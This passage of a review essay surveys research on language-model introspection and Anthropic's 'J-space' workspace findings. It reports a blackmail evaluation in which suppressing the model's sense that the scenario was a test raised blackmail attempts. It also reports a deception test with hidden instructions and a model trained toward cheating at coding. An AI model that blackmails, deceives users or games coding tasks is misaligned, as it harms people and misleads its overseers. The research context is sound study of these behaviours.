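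The main gate responded to injections much more weakly in the base model than in the finished one, and removing the refusal direction left its response intact. So later training seems to have developed the gate, independently of refusal. This circuit developed within the model, unlike the second-order networks that researchers attached to other networks. But Macar and colleagues did not examine the gates before and after preference optimisation alone, so they haven't shown that this stage produced them.

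### Detecting a disturbance and guessing the rest

Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming. When the researchers made the model begin its answer by claiming an injection, resetting the gates lowered the rate at which it named the right concept from 57.7% to 46.2%. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection and naming are separate, and that a model detects that something is unusual without identifying it, then guesses. They attribute correct guesses to the injection, which continues while the model writes and makes the right word more likely.

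The paper's best evidence is the model's wrong guesses. If detecting a concept gave the model partial access to it, the wrong guesses should resemble the concept. Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", and most of the rest also named common, concrete things. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

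Lederman and Mahowald also changed how often the model named the injected concept without much changing how often it detected the injection. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the concept far less, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. When they made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

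The controls also cast doubt on some detections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had been injected as to claim that it had been injected itself. At one of the better layers, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials with an injection. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so a general tendency to make false claims after an injection doesn't explain the whole effect.

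This account resembles the unexpected-event hypothesis about human learning, in which people notice something odd about their own performance and then look for a reason. In both cases, noticing the oddity does not reveal its cause. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the model has accurate self-knowledge that an injection occurred, but its correct answer about what was injected may come from a different process.

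### When detection counts as introspection

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that detecting a disturbance can itself be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. In the study's task, the model saw ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one word or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had written. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights found the right word in 44–66% of injection trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten words would give 10%.

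Zou and colleagues traced the answers to *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that bring information from one position in the text to another. 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" influenced which one. In one experiment, they combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one word with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' injection in about 38–40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' injection in 3–5%. When they set the gate heads to their output without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the position. They conclude that the report isn't a direct translation of the injected pattern. This indirectly supports a metacognitive representation, but it doesn't establish the second-order computation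 that Singh and colleagues require.

Zou and colleagues also injected random patterns of the same size. The models located these less often than chance and claimed an injection no more often than on control trials. The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to the content of an injection, not just to its presence. However, from a large vocabulary, they had chosen the 300 concepts that each model located best, and they did not select the random patterns. Their result is also consistent with models guessing the content, because a mechanism could respond to concepts and not to random patterns without identifying which concept was injected.

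### Reports that appear during pretraining

Some kinds of report don't require preference optimisation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested earlier checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. The model read nine sentences and had to say which one the researchers had altered by injecting a pattern into the model's activations. The injected pattern was four times as large as a typical activation pattern. The researchers also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations.

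| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The probe could therefore easily read the location long before the model could report it, and the model learned to report it without any preference optimisation. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model received no examples. The model's score also depends on the injection layer. When the injection was at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished base model was right only 37.7% of the time.

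These results are compatible with those of Macar and colleagues. Asking which sentence changed implies that one did, so the model never has to decide whether anything changed. A base model might locate changes well and still report a change when there was none. Rubin and colleagues did not test this.

Locating an injection may be fairly easy, because even a network with random weights carries a trace of the injection to later words. A model could learn to use that trace without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

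### Training directly on injected states

Supervised finetuning can produce accurate reports if its examples contain them. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained Llama models to give that sentence's number. They tested the models on this task and on a task they had not been trained on, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The table shows average accuracy across layers and injection strengths.

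| Model | Locating, before | Locating, after | Comparing strength, before | Comparing strength, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

Chance is 10% for locating an injection and 50% for comparing strengths. In another version, the smallest model also learned to name the concept, and its average on the comparison rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above chance. Hahami and colleagues take this rise as evidence that the model learned a general way to read its own activations. But each pair of sentences appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so a model that always chose the same sentence would score 50%. The untrained model scored lower because it usually chose the weaker injection, and part of the gain may just be the loss of this tendency.

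The training transferred to some extent. At its best combination of layer and strengths, the trained model made every comparison correctly, whereas the untrained model never got more than 49.9% right. The training also had to use meaningful patterns, since the smallest model located only 14.9% of concept injections after training on random noise. Always injecting at the same layer during training reached 28.2%, and changing the layer at each step worked much better.

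### A new way to read a state, or recoded knowledge?

The type of training clearly affects what models report, but none of these experiments shows that the ability to report internal states comes from recoding earlier knowledge. Researchers inject a concept moments before asking about it, so the model hasn't learned and mastered it as a child masters articles or block balancing. The training may have given the model a new way to detect such states, or made it more likely to report those it could already detect.

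The OLMo results come closest to the order that Karmiloff-Smith's theory predicts, because information about the injection is present in the network before the model can report it. But some of this information is present before the network has learned anything, and pretraining keeps adding new text. To test for recoding, researchers could look in the supervised checkpoint for a signal that separates injection trials from control trials. They would then have to show that preference optimisation changes the signal's format, and that undoing this change removes the reports.

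## Do the same representations serve reasoning and self-report?

A model might use one representation of a fact to solve problems and another to talk about them, so it could reason well and still describe its reasoning wrongly. If it used the same representation for both, recoding knowledge into that format would make it available both for new tasks and for report, so transfer and self-description could share a mechanism. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such a format in Anthropic's Claude models by identifying the representations that a model is disposed to put into words, then testing whether it also reasons with them.

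### Turning a layer's activity into words

A transformer keeps a state h for each position in the text, and every layer reads this state and adds to it. The final state determines the score of each possible next token. A small change to h in an earlier layer changes the final state at the same position and at later ones. The *Jacobian* is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit change in one number of the earlier state.

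These effects vary from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over 1,000 texts, and over all pairs of a position t and a position t′ that is the same or later:

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t)].

The *Jacobian lens* multiplies a state by J and applies the model's usual output step, which produces a ranked list of words. Suppose a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another. The average effect is zero, so the lens doesn't link that direction to "spider". If the push raises the score by 1 in both texts, the lens links the direction to "spider", even when the model is about to output a different word.

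The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with a J that leaves the state unchanged. Early layers use a different format from the output, so the logit lens works poorly there. The tuned lens learns to match the model's final prediction, and it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. For a question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

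The lens assigns one vector to each token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough token vectors could produce practically any state. To single out some states, Gurnee and colleagues limit the number of vectors. The *J-space* contains the states that have the form

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k,

where each v is a token's vector, no c is negative and k is usually at most 25. As a small example, take states with two numbers and three words with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If k is 1, the J-space is three half-lines from the origin, and most states lie outside it. If k is 2, it covers the whole plane. In the Claude models, the part of a state that lies in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

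### One edit can change both a report and an inference

To test what the J-space does, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of a state lies along the vectors for two words, then swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named their own language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French. It also gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. Across eight passages, the model's reports and inferences matched the swapped-in language on almost every trial. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

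A single edit changed both the report and the reasoning, which is the most direct evidence that they share a representation. However, the report was about the passage rather than the model. In a test closer to self-report, the model silently chose a sport and then named it. Swapping the representation of "soccer" for that of "rugby" changed its answer to rugby.

Because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words, those directions will have some influence on reports. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also found patterns for concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. They did the same for the unstated step in two-hop questions such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing "spider" with "ant" in that step changes the answer from 8 to 6.

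| What the researchers swapped | Naming a silent choice: new item in top five answers | Two-hop question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate pattern | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that pattern | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variance in the first experiment and roughly 10–15% in the second, yet it accounted for most of the effect in both. The last row suggests the non-J-space part works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

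The best layers for swapping the intermediate concept came before the best layers for swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the swap affected the model's reasoning, and didn't change the answer merely because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8". An arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, provides stronger evidence. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Later layers evidently performed the remaining steps on whichever number they received.

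Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space. A model that reports from the J-space could therefore state an intermediate result correctly without access to how it computed that result. This would help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right sum but described the method taught in schools.

One set of vectors can also affect both a decision and what the model says about its situation. In a test that gives Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early on. With the vectors for such words removed, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. But the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, so the changed text may have caused part of the change in its decisions.

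### Sending one fact to different questions

If many processes use the same representation, replacing it should change the answers to many questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes one case in which a model gave China's capital, language, continent and currency after researchers replaced its representation of France with that of China.

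The full experiment was less consistent. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and numbers, with four kinds of question for each. The expected answer came first in 76 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At the normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly active in the J-space. The model may represent small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form that doesn't match the vectors for single number words. The results are strong evidence that the model can use its knowledge of countries flexibly, but weak evidence that it can do so with knowledge in general.

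### Bringing knowledge into the J-space on demand

The clearest case of recoding involves line length. To continue a passage with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line. When Sonnet 4.5 did this, number words were absent from the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line.

When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to state a number. The swap changed that answer from F to S. Results were similar across 11 passages.

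The count is implicit while it only guides line breaks, and becomes explicit when the model must use it in a new way to answer a question. But unlike redescription in children, this recoding happens within a single reading of the text and in response to a question.

Instructions can also change what enters the J-space. When asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space in successive layers. Such words almost never appeared without an instruction. But mentioning a concept or problem was enough to bring it into the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added little. Telling the model not to think about it did little to keep it out, while saying it was irrelevant to the task worked better. The model therefore seems to have some deliberate control over what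 enters the J-space, but that control is limited.

This control was limited to the J-space. When the model had to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" became much more active in the J-space, but the output of a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed, hardly changed.

In a version of the concept-injection test, the researchers added a word's vector only while the model read the user's message. They then began the model's answer with a statement that it had noticed a thought, and the model named the right concept in most trials. The model did not have to detect whether a concept was present, so the test measured only whether it could name one. Removing the 1% of attention heads that best copied J-space content between positions cut correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce them.

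### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each position, they removed the ten most active word vectors across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, judged grammar, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from passages about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. It also did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

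They interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But the tasks on which performance held up also mostly require choosing or copying an answer, while those on which it fell require producing one. TriviaQA mostly tests recall, so its decline does not fit their division neatly. Mathematics problems separate the two explanations better. Suppression did much less harm when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, even though writing them out requires producing more text. Writing presumably reduces the need to hold intermediate results in the J-space.

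Suppression also made the model's descriptions of its own experience detached and mechanical, though still fluent. The same happened when it described an imagined person waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so this result doesn't show that the model was reading its own states.

### A shared workspace in the middle layers

The experiments draw on global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. In this account, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them, including those that produce speech. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which neurons with long-range connections broadcast the information.

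In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space behaves like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. The lens gives mostly noise before this band and mainly shows the next word after it. Within the band, the next layer's nonlinear units amplify J-space vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which would help many processes read them.

The lens might fail in early layers, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for the boundary without it. They gave the model a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the model's internal state changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the state stayed close to that of one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Workspace theorists call a similar all-or-nothing change in the brain *ignition*.

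Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, had asked for evidence of ignition and limited capacity. About 25 word vectors are active at once, well above the usual estimates of three or four items in human working memory, but many of these words are related. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six recent ones were present across the band, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache see these results as signs of limited capacity but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those in people.

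They also point out that the J-space has no dedicated units and that a transformer lacks the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain. Successive layers, and the text a model writes and rereads, might partly replace those loops. Their commentary was one of several that Anthropic invited from neuroscientists, philosophers and interpretability researchers. Some of the experiments came out of their exchanges with the team, so the commentary is not a fully independent check.

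Another experiment that followed from their suggestions complicates the idea of a single shared representation. The model read a description that implied France, then was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early layers of the band barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The representation apparently helps suppress the answer in the early layers and produce it in the late ones.

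### What further training adds

Dehaene and Naccache distinguish two requirements for consciousness in a machine. *Global availability* means the system can use a piece of information flexibly, and *self-monitoring* means it can represent and reason about itself. These correspond roughly to what the transfer and self-description claims require. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows early signs of the second. On their functional view, consciousness consists of these two properties, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

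The base model already has a J-space that affects its answers, but later training changes what appears there. As the models read a user's message mentioning taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the finished model's J-space contained "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's contained words such as "pain" and "feels" at the same point. The finished model seems to represent the assistant's reaction earlier, though both models can produce a similar reply.

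The finished model also shows possible signs of self-monitoring. When the researchers told it not to think about a concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared in its J-space on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the base model. These words never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. But the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were few successes to compare with the failures. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have been responding to the instruction rather than to its own failure.

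Content in the J-space does not always reach the output. When the researchers began the model's answer with an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, but the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. A representation can therefore be in a format suited to report and still conflict with what the model says.

### Changing behaviour by training the report

If reasoning and report share representations, teaching a model what to say about a situation should also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with *counterfactual reflection training*. They collected unfinished transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on tasks and added a request to stop and reflect. To produce a target reflection, they gave the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. They then removed the principles from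 the prompt and trained the model only on the reflection.

Nobody asked the model to reflect in either test. In one, it had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. In the other, it had hidden instructions to deceive the user. Another model graded its dishonesty from 0 to 1. The researchers then removed the vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

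| Model | Invented bug | Invented bug, vectors removed | Hidden instructions | Hidden instructions, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Removing the vectors eliminated most of the benefit in the first test. In the second, it made both models more dishonest but left about three quarters of the difference between them. The shared-representation account therefore explains the first result well but the second only in part.

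This comparison does not hold the data fixed, because the reflections applied principles in contexts where the model might not have applied them before. Training on text about honesty could also make a model more honest in general. A useful control would be to train another copy of the model on the same reflections paired with unrelated transcripts.

Here, training on descriptions came first and the behaviour followed, which reverses the order that redescription predicts. The order was similar in another model, which researchers trained first on documents describing ways to cheat at coding and then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its J-space at the start of ordinary coding answers after the document training alone, and reinforcement learning made them more prominent.

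Neither case refutes Karmiloff-Smith's theory, because the theory is about descriptions that a learner works out from its own skill, and these models learned their descriptions from text. Both cases are closer to Dennett's suggestion that children learn words first and later use them to organise what they do.

### Recoded during learning, or learned in that format?

A model could develop a format that many processes share without recoding old knowledge. For example, a model that already represents France in the J-space might learn a new fact about France in a form that other processes can use immediately. Gurnee and colleagues compared base and finished models, but they do not know when the J-space emerges in pretraining, whether it emerges suddenly, how it depends on model size, or what causes a representation to enter it.

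The lens gives an incomplete picture too. It covers only concepts that have a single-token name, and it lists words without showing how they relate. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. In an appendix, they extend the method to longer words and phrases, but the extensions have their own problems. For example, they sometimes skip to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

All the main experiments use Claude models, but Anthropic has released code and a demonstration that applies the lens to open models. With saved checkpoints from an open model, researchers could test whether a skill moves into the J-space after the model has mastered it. Line length would be a good test case because a model can use it without putting it into words. Researchers would find a checkpoint that breaks lines correctly but can't state their length, then continue training on the same text and recompute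 the lens as the weights change. If the model became able to use line length to answer new questions, removing the length from the J-space should make those answers fail but leave line breaking intact. If the model could state the length as soon as it could use it, the experiment would show no sign of a separate recoding stage.
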